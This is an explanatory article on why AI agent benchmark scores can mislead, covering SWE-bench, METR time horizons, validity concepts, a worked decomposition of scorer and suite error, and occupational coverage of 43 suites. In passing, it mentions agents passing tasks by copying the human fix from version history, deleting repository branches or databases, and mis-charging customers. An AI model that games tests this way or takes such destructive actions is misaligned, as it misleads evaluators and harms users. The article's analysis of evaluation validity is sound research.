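# Unrepresentative task suites and invalid automated scorers in AI agent evaluations

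## How agents are tested and what is concluded from the score

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the output and decides on the next step, until it submits a result or something stops it. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web, operate desktop programs and do office work. To measure how well an agent does such work, developers and outside researchers run it on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. A scorer then marks each run as a pass or a fail. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a program that compares strings or checks the state of a database, or a second language model. The agent's score is the share of tasks marked as passes.

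A manager who sees a high score on a coding suite may hand coding work to the agent. A safety team that sees a low score on a hacking suite may conclude that the model is safe to release. Both inferences are sound only if the tasks represent what the agent will do outside the test and the scorer measures the property that the manager or the safety team cares about. Researchers who have examined widely used suites since 2024 have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

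### One coding task, from issue to verdict

The best-known suite for coding agents is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the history of twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users of these projects report bugs in posts called issues. A contributor may respond with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. The team then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing.

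One of the remaining tasks is sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713. Sphinx builds documentation pages from Python code. In the issue, a user reported that one of its extensions wrongly formatted any section headed "Other Parameters" when the napoleon_use_param setting was on. The user included the suspect code and examples that reproduced the error.

For this task, the agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository as it stood just before the human fix. The task record, whose fields the SWE-bench documentation lists, also contains material the agent does not see: the human fix (the "gold patch"), the tests that came with it, and two lists of test names. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the bug is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests are regression tests that pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether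 the new code has broken something else. When the agent submits, the evaluation software resets the repository to its old state, applies the agent's edits and runs the tests on both lists. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

Jimenez and colleagues traced one attempt at the Sphinx task by SWE-Llama, a model they had fine-tuned. The model found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. One of the tests builds documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected output. That test failed, so the attempt was scored "not resolved", with no credit for finding the right function.

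In this scorer, a median of 51 tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. Only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test, so in most tasks a single test determines whether the agent has fixed the reported bug. The tests check only what the code does, so a correct patch can pass even if it is written differently from the merged one. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a bug in the Django web framework that later became a SWE-bench task, and suggested changing the symbols at both ends of a search pattern. The developer who took up the ticket changed only the one at the end, after confirming that the existing and suggested symbols for the beginning behave identically there. A line-by-line comparison with the merged patch would reject Grosse's correct suggestion, whereas a test that feeds usernames to the validator would accept both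 versions.

The researchers gave SWE-Llama the files that needed editing, and it wrote its patch in a single pass. Agents have to find those files themselves, using a scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. One scaffold, SWE-agent, provides a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks syntax, and a search tool. The choice of scaffold can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of the suite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% from a DeepSeek model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. A SWE-bench score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. For this reason,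 the SWE-bench leaderboard ranks whole systems and has a separate "Bash Only" section for comparing models.

Automated scoring is attractive because it saves time and labor. Once somebody has written the tests, anyone can reuse them on a new system, they run quickly, and no human has to read the code, according to *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. The same update questions whether such scorers measure enough.

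### The time horizon

A percentage on SWE-bench has no obvious meaning to someone who does not know the tasks. METR has tried to give agent scores a more natural unit, and much of the public discussion of AI progress now uses it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

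$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for the task, p(t) the agent's chance of success, and β the steepness of the decline. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter: if β were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, the agent is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer with little or no knowledge of the project, who will be slower than a colleague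 who has worked on it for years. The horizon is also still a score on one suite with automatic scorers. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and nearly all technical, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

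### From score to deployment

AI companies use scores like these to make decisions. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. The Framework's categories have since changed, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* still describes accurate capability measurement as important for deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Framework. It also reports that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended that suite in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create.

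*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of the steps between a score and a decision: from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from capability to safe deployment.

An agent's score may not reflect its capability. An agent that passes the Sphinx task may have understood the bug, or it may have found the human fix in the repository's version history, in which case its pass is no evidence of skill at fixing bugs. An agent that fails may lack the skill, or its scaffold may lack a tool it needed.

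An agent's score can correctly measure its capability without showing that the agent is useful. The agent may still do badly in a company's private code, which is unlike anything in its training data, or it may write fixes that work but that maintainers would not merge.

Concluding from a pass rate that an agent is safe to deploy is a separate mistake, because pass-or-fail scoring discards most of what the agent did. A coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the repository both score zero. In customer-service tests, agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a pass rate counts these errors the same as harmless failures.

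In this scheme, conclusions about usefulness and safety both start from capability, but they need different evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that a safety analysis may need only a handful of confirmed incidents. One deleted production database is enough to worry a buyer. A handful of anecdotes cannot support a claim about usefulness, because that claim is about how often things go right.

The steps are less distinct than the scheme suggests, as the paper concedes. Suppose an evaluator stops a hacking agent after a fixed amount of computation. If the evaluation was meant to measure the agent's general ability to attack systems, the limit makes the score a bad measure of that ability. If it was meant to measure this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is accurate, but it is unclear whether a real attacker would stop at the same point. The evaluator has to state what the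 score is supposed to measure before anyone can tell which step failed.

### The vocabulary of validity

Kirgis and colleagues call the first step a matter of internal validity and the second one of external validity. Both terms come from social science. In a 1963 work on experiments in education, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley said that an experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the observed difference, and external validity if the effect carries over to other people, settings and measures.

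External validity transfers to agents with little change, but internal validity does not, because a benchmark run has no treatment whose effect anyone wants to isolate. Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" to ask whether the score reflects the capability. That question is closer to what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out that idea in 1955 for qualities, such as personality traits, that no single observation can settle. Researchers need several kinds of evidence, which they gather by checking whether test scores relate to other things as the theory of the trait predicts. Skill at software engineering is a quality of this sort, and its signs include passing hidden tests and writing code that colleagues can maintain.

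A third idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters sampled people carefully but then tested them in a few contrived situations. He called for "representative design", in which the researcher also samples situations from the environment where the behaviour normally occurs. Brunswik's complaint applies to task suites because they are samples of situations.

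Work on agent benchmarks has added its own pair of terms. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask for two equivalences. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the capability that the task is meant to test. An evaluation has *outcome validity* if the scorer returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. Written as a line:

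capability ⇔ success at the task ⇔ favourable verdict

Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the capability being tested, or when an agent that has the capability fails because the task is impossible. Outcome validity fails when the scorer accepts bad work because its tests are too weak (a false pass) or rejects good work because they are too rigid (a false fail). Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular suites and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

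One example from Zhu and colleagues could be classed as a flaw in either the tasks or the scorer. In the airline part of τ-bench, a suite of simulated customer-service requests, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of task validity, because the empty agent succeeds without knowing any ticket rules. But the scorer could also be at fault, since it does not distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. The classification depends on whether "success" means that the ticket stayed unchanged or that the agent handled the customer properly.

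Outcome validity is close to scorer validity, the degree to which a scorer's verdicts track the intended property, meaning whatever the evaluation is meant to measure. The two differ when the intended property is broader than the task as set. For example, suppose a patch fixes the Sphinx bug but ignores every convention of the project. A pass is correct if the task is to fix the bug, but false if the evaluator wants to know whether maintainers could use the patch.

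A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the capability it is meant to test. Representativeness is a property of the whole suite: how closely it matches the mix of tasks and conditions that the agent will meet in use. A suite of valid tasks can still be unrepresentative. For example, 500 valid Python bug-fixing tasks would reveal very little about an agent that will be used to design mobile apps.

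Raising task validity can make a suite less representative. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that AI developers came to report results on with each new model. To produce it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, which removed 68.3% of them. The screening made sense for measuring skill, since failing a task that nobody could understand does not show a lack of skill. But Brand and Denain observe that it left a biased sample of real programming, because the remaining issues are all clearly written with unambiguous solutions, while most engineers spend their days on unclear and ambiguous requests.

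## The two assumptions behind a score, written out

Suppose a company wants to know how often a coding agent will succeed at its work, and all it has is the agent's score of 62.5% on a public suite. To get from that number to an expectation, someone at the company has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The scorer marked 62.5% of the agent's runs on the suite as passes.
2. The runs that passed have the intended property, and the runs that failed lack it.
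3. The agent succeeds as often on the company's tasks as on the suite's tasks.
4. So the agent will succeed on about 62.5% of the company's tasks.

The score establishes only the first line. The second is an assumption about the scorer, and the third is an assumption about the suite. Benchmark developers often don't disclose how shaky these assumptions are. Of the ten suites that Zhu and colleagues assessed, eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

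The argument can hold even if some verdicts are wrong. If the scorer wrongly passes ten runs and wrongly fails ten others, the score is the same as if all twenty verdicts had been right. The third line is harder to defend, because suite tasks and real tasks come from different places. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, describe an agent's trustworthiness as an average over the situations it meets in deployment, and a benchmark as a sample from a different, narrower set. Where the two sets differ, the benchmark average is a poor estimate of the deployment average. They expect the estimate to be worst for rare events with serious consequences, which a narrow sample tends to leave out.

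### Splitting the gap

Some notation makes it possible to measure how far each assumption is off. Let Q be the suite and P the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks the agent meets in use. Let S be 1 if the scorer passes a run and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the run truly has the intended property. The reported score is then E_Q[S], the average verdict on the suite, while the company wants E_P[Y], the average true success in use. Adding and subtracting E_Q[Y], the agent's true success on the suite, gives

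$$E_Q[S]-E_P[Y]=\underbrace{\left(E_Q[S]-E_Q[Y]\right)}_{\text{scorer error}}+\underbrace{\left(E_Q[Y]-E_P[Y]\right)}_{\text{suite error}}$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any agent, suite and scorer. Epidemiologists split bias similarly. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* divides the total bias of an estimate from a selected group into an internal part and a remainder. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* advises researchers who cannot tell the two parts apart to imagine an idealised repeat of the study with every internal bias removed. For an agent evaluation, the idealised repeat would use the same suite with a perfect scorer, and its score would be E_Q[Y].

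The scorer error depends on three numbers. Let p be the agent's true success on the suite, a the false-pass rate (the share of unsuccessful runs that the scorer accepts) and b the false-fail rate (the share of successful runs that it rejects). The scorer passes a fraction 1 − b of the successful runs and a fraction a of the others, so

$$E_Q[S]=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)$$

and subtracting p leaves a(1 − p) − bp. False passes come out of the agent's failures, so they inflate the scores of weak agents most. With a false-pass rate of 0.30, an agent that never succeeds at anything scores 30%.

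An evaluator who knows a and b can solve this equation for p, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for model judges, but a and b are often unknown. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined five configurations of four agent benchmarks and could not quantify scoring quality for any of them. Three of the benchmarks each apply a single fixed rule and have no second rater for comparison. The fourth relies partly on a language model, and nobody has published a comparison of that model's grades with human grades.

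### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds on 60% of well-specified tasks, where the request makes clear what a correct result would be, and on 10% of ill-specified ones. The suite's developers have screened out most of the ill-specified tasks, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, but the company's engineers write many ill-specified requests.

| | Agent's true success | Share of suite | Share of deployment |
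|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified tasks | 0.60 | 80% | 30% |
| Ill-specified tasks | 0.10 | 20% | 70% |
| All tasks | | success 0.50 | success 0.25 |

Half of the runs in the suite succeeded. The scorer has a false-pass rate of 0.30 and a false-fail rate of 0.05, so it passes 30% of the failed runs and 95% of the successful ones, which gives a score of 0.15 + 0.475 = 0.625. The true success rate in deployment is 0.25, so the score is too high by 0.375. Of this gap, 0.125 is scorer error (0.625 − 0.50) and 0.25 is suite error (0.50 − 0.25).

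A perfect scorer would lower the score to 0.50, still twice the true rate. If the company instead keeps the lenient scorer and rebuilds the suite with its own 30/70 mix, the suite error disappears, but the score only falls to about 0.46. The new suite is harder, so the agent fails more often and the scorer wrongly passes more failures, which raises the scorer error from 0.125 to about 0.21. An evaluator who measures the scorer error on one suite therefore can't apply that figure to another, even if a and b stay the same.

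The example also assumes that the agent does equally well on suite tasks and real tasks of the same kind. If the company's well-specified tasks are harder than the suite's, that difference adds to the suite error, and reweighting the two kinds of task will not remove it.

The split between suite error and scorer error also depends on the definition of Y. τ-bench gave passes to an agent that returned nothing. Those passes count as suite error if success means leaving the ticket unchanged, and as scorer error if it means answering the customer properly.

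The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the same agent and suite are used with a strict scorer that accepts no bad work but rejects half of the good work. The scorer error is now −0.25 and the suite error is still +0.25, so the score is 0.25, exactly the true success rate in deployment. This match depends on the agent's particular success rates. If a later version succeeds on 40% of ill-specified tasks instead of 10%, its true success rate in deployment rises from 0.25 to 0.46, but its score rises only from 0.25 to 0.28. If the strict scorer is repaired instead, the original agent's score rises to 0.50, which is a less accurate estimate of its success in deployment than the score before the repair.

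Caban proposes a different model, in which the validity of an evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its scoring. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban presents the model as a heuristic, and it is a reasonable warning that problems at several stages add up. But each stage in the model can only reduce validity, so the model cannot represent errors with opposite signs. It also doesn't estimate how far a particular score is from the truth, or in which direction.

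### What each kind of conclusion needs

A claim about a level, such as "this agent resolves 60% of our tickets" or "this model is below the danger threshold", depends on the score's actual value, so both scorer error and suite error have to be small. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compared grades from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a group of agent benchmarks and found that switching to the other model family shifted the agents' scores but not their ranking. A pass mark set under one grader therefore has to be set again when the grader changes.

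A ranking can be correct despite large scoring errors, as long as they do not favour one agent. If two agents have true success p₁ and p₂ on the suite and the scorer has the same a and b for both, their scores differ by (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂). With the lenient scorer above, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5 points. The order is right if a + b is below 1. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) offers a related explanation for why a small subset of tasks predicts agents' ranks more robustly than their scores: a subset that shifts or stretches every agent's score in the same way does not change their order.

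Scoring errors do not always affect all agents equally. A Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both a scaffold written for that benchmark and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks whose solution queries or changes the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, and HAL stored these ungraded runs as failures. The grader had run on 98% of the specialised scaffold's episodes and 51% of the general one's. When Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

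Most of that rise comes from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so it doesn't show 13 points of hidden skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general scaffold's score still rose from 28% to 33%. Each of the 23 newly passed runs contains the required change, so they were wrongly marked as failures. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and now label the general scaffold's results on these tasks as a lower bound.

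Suite error can reverse a ranking even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose a rival to the agent in the worked example succeeds on 50% of well-specified tasks and 30% of ill-specified ones. The rival's success rate is 0.46 on the suite, below the agent's 0.50, but 0.36 in deployment, above the agent's 0.25.

Scores show a trend reliably only if the scorer's error rates stay constant from one agent to the next. If true success on the suite stays at 0.50 while the false-pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40, perhaps because newer agents write more plausible wrong answers, the score rises from 62.5% to 67.5% with no progress. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found a drift of this kind in model judges. Three judges read patches from 35 configurations of a simple coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. On the same tasks, the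 judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. In one upgrade, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a configuration with a newer scaffold and higher reasoning effort, the test-based success rate fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The success rates based on two of the judges' verdicts rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. The tests Li used as the reference also make mistakes, and if they wrongly reject more patches from strong agents, some of the apparent drift comes from the judges correctly accepting those patches.

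Trends also become unreliable when somebody changes the scorer between two measurements. The developers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, revised the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks in one release. Liu re-graded four older sets of results under the new criteria, and the scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, although the agents' recorded behaviour was the same. Even with a fixed and perfect scorer, progress on the suite can overstate progress in deployment. If the agent in the worked example improves from 60% to 80% on well-specified tasks and doesn't improve on the others, it gains 16 points on the suite and 6 in deployment.

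A claim of inability, such as "this model cannot carry out these attacks", depends mainly on the false-fail rate, because false fails can hide an ability, while false passes can only raise the score. The score is at least (1 − b)p, where b is the false-fail rate and p is the true success rate on the suite, so p is at most the score divided by 1 − b. With a score of 2%, the agent succeeds on at most 2.1% of the suite if b is 0.05, but could be succeeding on as much as 20% if b is 0.90. This limit applies only to the suite, so the claim also requires that the suite include the kinds of task at which the agent might succeed.

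### Sampling error and systematic error

Evaluators often publish a score with a confidence interval. If the suite in the worked example has 500 tasks, the usual 95% interval around the score of 62.5% runs from about 58% to 67%. Neither the agent's true success rate on the suite (50%) nor its true success rate in deployment (25%) falls inside that interval.

Evaluators often calculate such an interval by drawing 500 tasks at random from the suite, with replacement, computing the score, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Each draw has roughly the same 80/20 mix of tasks and reuses the scorer's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The interval therefore reflects sampling error, the chance variation in which tasks entered the suite. It does not measure scorer error or suite error, which are systematic and would recur in any suite that the same people built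 and scored in the same way. Using 5,000 such tasks would narrow the interval to about 61% to 64% without correcting either error.

Much statistical work on evaluation aims to narrow intervals. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), for instance, divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, which cut the median interval width on a coding benchmark by 30.6%. This helps estimate E_Q[S] more precisely on the same budget, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to E_P[Y].

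Evaluators can widen a score's confidence interval to cover some of the error they leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt as sources of random variation. In its safety and ideology tasks, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small. The understatement gets worse as the data grow, because more data does not average out the choice of judge. This correction works only for errors on which judges differ, so varying the judge will not reveal bad patches that every judge accepts.

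Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how much extra tasks can improve a ranking of models. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing and divides the variation in scores among its sources. A model may be better across the board, better on particular tasks, or better with a particular scaffold. With n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

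$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model×task}}/n+\sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}/k+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/(nk)}$$

Here σ²_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and the other terms are variance that can change the ranking. A value of 1 means the ranking would stay the same under new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and a value near 0 means it is mostly noise. As n grows, the terms divided by n approach zero, but the model-and-scaffold term does not change. The HAL benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds each, so this term is often large.

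Hardy and colleagues calculated how much the reliability of each of the nine HAL benchmarks would rise with unlimited similar tasks. The largest gain was on τ-bench's airline tasks, from 0.572 to 0.669. Online-Mind2Web, a suite of tasks on live websites, would go from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps far more, raising the projected reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are specific to the models and scaffolds tested. Today's leading models are close in ability, which lowers reliability on any benchmark, and two or three scaffolds give little basis for estimating how much scaffolds matter.

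Reliability also depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. On the same nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, because a scaffold's advantage then counts as part of the system being ranked. Models' absolute scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several, and the team concluded that the HAL data cannot support reliable absolute scores.

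All of these figures rest on the assumption that the verdicts are correct. A benchmark can be "reliable but invalid", in the paper's words, as the airline tasks illustrate. They come from the leaderboard on which Liu found the ungraded runs, and HAL has not changed its archived results, so the reliability analysis probably includes those runs as failures. Because almost all of them used one scaffold, the method would treat the resulting gap as a real difference between scaffolds. Adding more airline tasks with the same grader would only measure that false difference more precisely.

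## Which kinds of work the tasks cover

In the worked example, ill-specified requests made up 20% of the suite but 70% of the company's work. This is a flaw in coverage, which means the kinds of work in a suite and their shares. A kind of work with the wrong share poses a different problem from one that is missing. Suppose a company's agent spends a third of its time fixing bugs, a third moving data between databases and a third reviewing code for security holes. The only available suite has 95 bug fixes, five database moves and no security reviews. The evaluator can count the five database results more heavily, but has no security review results to count.

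### What 43 suites contain

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in each occupation. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, suites of web browsing, office work and laboratory science tasks, and two benchmarks for robots.

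The team gave GPT-5 the text of each sampled task and asked it to pick every category that applied from each of two lists. One list sorts work by domain, from 23 broad job families down to single occupations and their tasks. The other sorts it by skill, with 41 activities such as "getting information". The team then compared the number of examples in each domain with the number of people who work there and with their total pay.

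Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the suites. By the team's count it holds 7.6% of US employment. Some of the neglected domains consist largely of physical work, which a software agent could not do anyway. Three of them do not:

| Domain | Share of its work that is digital | Share of suite examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
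| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues also report coverage, the share of categories that at least one task involves. Together, the 43 suites cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 85.4% of the skills. SWE-bench covers three job families, and GDPval, OpenAI's suite of 220 professional tasks, covers 11. Because one task is enough for a category to count, legal work is counted as covered with 0.3% of the examples.

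The examples are concentrated in two skills, getting information and working with computers, and few involve interacting with other people. Wang and colleagues stress that these two skills account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by how much each skill matters in each job. The average across all 41 skills is 2.4%, so the two skills have a typical share of employment but a far larger than average share of the tasks.

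Broad categories can hide gaps within an occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) labels its tasks by O\*NET occupation and counts how many of each occupation's work activities they test. Its 114 tasks for economists test two of the ten relevant activities, and adding more tasks of the same sort would leave the other eight untested.

Coverage can be narrow even within one customer-service suite. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service task by the sequence of tools it requires, such as looking up a reservation, searching for flights and then changing the booking. Benchmark designers usually write a scenario first and work out the tools afterwards, so the sequences they test depend on which scenarios they thought of. Keren and colleagues sampled varied sequences first and had a language model write a scenario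 around each. Their extension of τ²-bench more than doubles the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell from 82–94% on the original to 28–61% on the extension, depending on the domain and the simulated user.

That drop cannot be attributed to broader coverage alone, because the team also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and planted misleading records in the database. The broader suite is also not necessarily more representative. A language model judged whether each sequence was plausible, but plausible sequences may be rare among real customers.

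### How far to trust the mapping

Two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen examples to check GPT-5's labels. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In a larger check, described in an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. Errors at this rate could not explain why computing dominates, but they could easily distort the figures for small domains. If legal work makes up 0.3% of the examples, a random sample of 90 will usually contain none, so the smaller check is almost no test of how well GPT-5 recognises legal tasks.

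Some disagreements about how to label a task have no right answer. A request to build a music recommendation system could be labeled as media because of its subject or as computing because of its method. Similarly, a suite in which agents write software for lawyers could count as legal or as computing, depending on how the person or model assigning the labels interprets the task.

The percentages also depend on how the team sampled. GPT-5 labelled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. For the larger suites, the team drew tasks in batches of five until further batches added few new categories. This preserves the variety of a suite but not its size. WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, and SWE-bench, with 2,294, each contributed 300. The percentages therefore reflect a typical suite more closely than the whole pool of tasks. They are also calculated from 19,179 "examples", almost twice the number of tasks sampled,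 presumably because a task that touches several domains counts once in each.

The figures for digital work also need caution because a language model sorted each occupational task as either digital or physical, with no third option. Much of a manager's work is supervising, negotiating and settling disputes, which is neither. The 88% for management is therefore probably too high if "digital" is supposed to mean work that an agent at a computer could take over.

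Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts computer and mathematical occupations at 4% of US employment, about half of Wang and colleagues' 7.6%. Double counting may explain the difference. O\*NET splits some occupations in the official employment statistics into finer ones, and giving each finer occupation the original's full number of workers inflates the total. If 4% is right, the suites favour computing even more than Wang and colleagues suggest.

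### Representative of what?

A task suite can be representative of one population of tasks but not another. Employment and wage data both describe the work people do, whether or not anyone gives it to an agent. Weighting by employment counts every worker equally, while weighting by total pay gives more weight to well-paid fields such as management. Either weighting suits a claim about how much of the economy's work agents could do, but a claim about how often today's users get what they asked for requires data on use.

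The emphasis on computing looks much less lopsided when compared with use of Claude than with employment. Anthropic reports that computing makes up roughly 30% of Claude use. Management makes up 4% of Claude sessions, compared with 7% of employment. An evaluator would have to give each management task in Wang and colleagues' collection about five times its present weight to match employment (7 divided by 1.4), or about three times to match Claude sessions.

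Usage shares depend on whether the analyst counts people, sessions, or individual agent actions. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers were 23% of respondents, but management made up only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for things other than managing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of agent interactions, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made through the company's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. However, the number of calls is a poor measure of the number of jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes that the coding agent Claude Code splits its work into many small calls, which the company's analysis labels as separate tasks.

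Measures based on chat logs also tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) identified this weakness in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by surveying a nationally representative sample of US workers about their tasks. For example, Computertrends' *Generativní AI zasáhla většinu profesí. Ale málokdo využívá její plný potenciál* reports that 15% of conversations in OpenAI's data concern editing text, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists such a task. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a contract clause may appear in the logs as an editor. A suite built to match those logs would then have too many generic editing tasks and too few legal ones.

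Usage also changes quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's logs to show that the number of people using Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of users and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of developers. A suite that matched Codex usage in January would have had too few tasks involving reports, spreadsheets and contracts by summer.

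Researchers outside the AI companies have started to assemble public alternatives. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 skill files from GitHub with nearly 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. A skill file contains written instructions for an agent to repeat a piece of work, which makes it better evidence of delegation than a single chat. Among occupations that usually require a master's degree or more, those with higher pay matched the files less closely. But the people who publish such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters. The resulting index also ranks occupations without estimating each one's share of delegated work, so an evaluator cannot use it directly as a set of weights. *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers only coding agents, collects full records of sessions that developers started on public GitHub projects, so its tasks are ones that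 somebody wanted done. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and none come from private code.

All usage data are skewed toward work that agents already do tolerably well, because people stop giving them the rest. A suite matched to current use can estimate how often current users succeed, but it will overstate how well agents would do if companies gave them whole jobs. To learn how an agent will do on its work, a company should sample its own requests, including those its staff have not yet tried to give to an agent.

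### Why suites favour some kinds of work

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern they found more to convenience than to benchmark developers' views about which work matters. Developers favour domains where instructions are easy to write and a program can check the result. A software patch comes with tests, whereas a reorganisation plan or a legal strategy may take an expert hours to judge, and experts may disagree.

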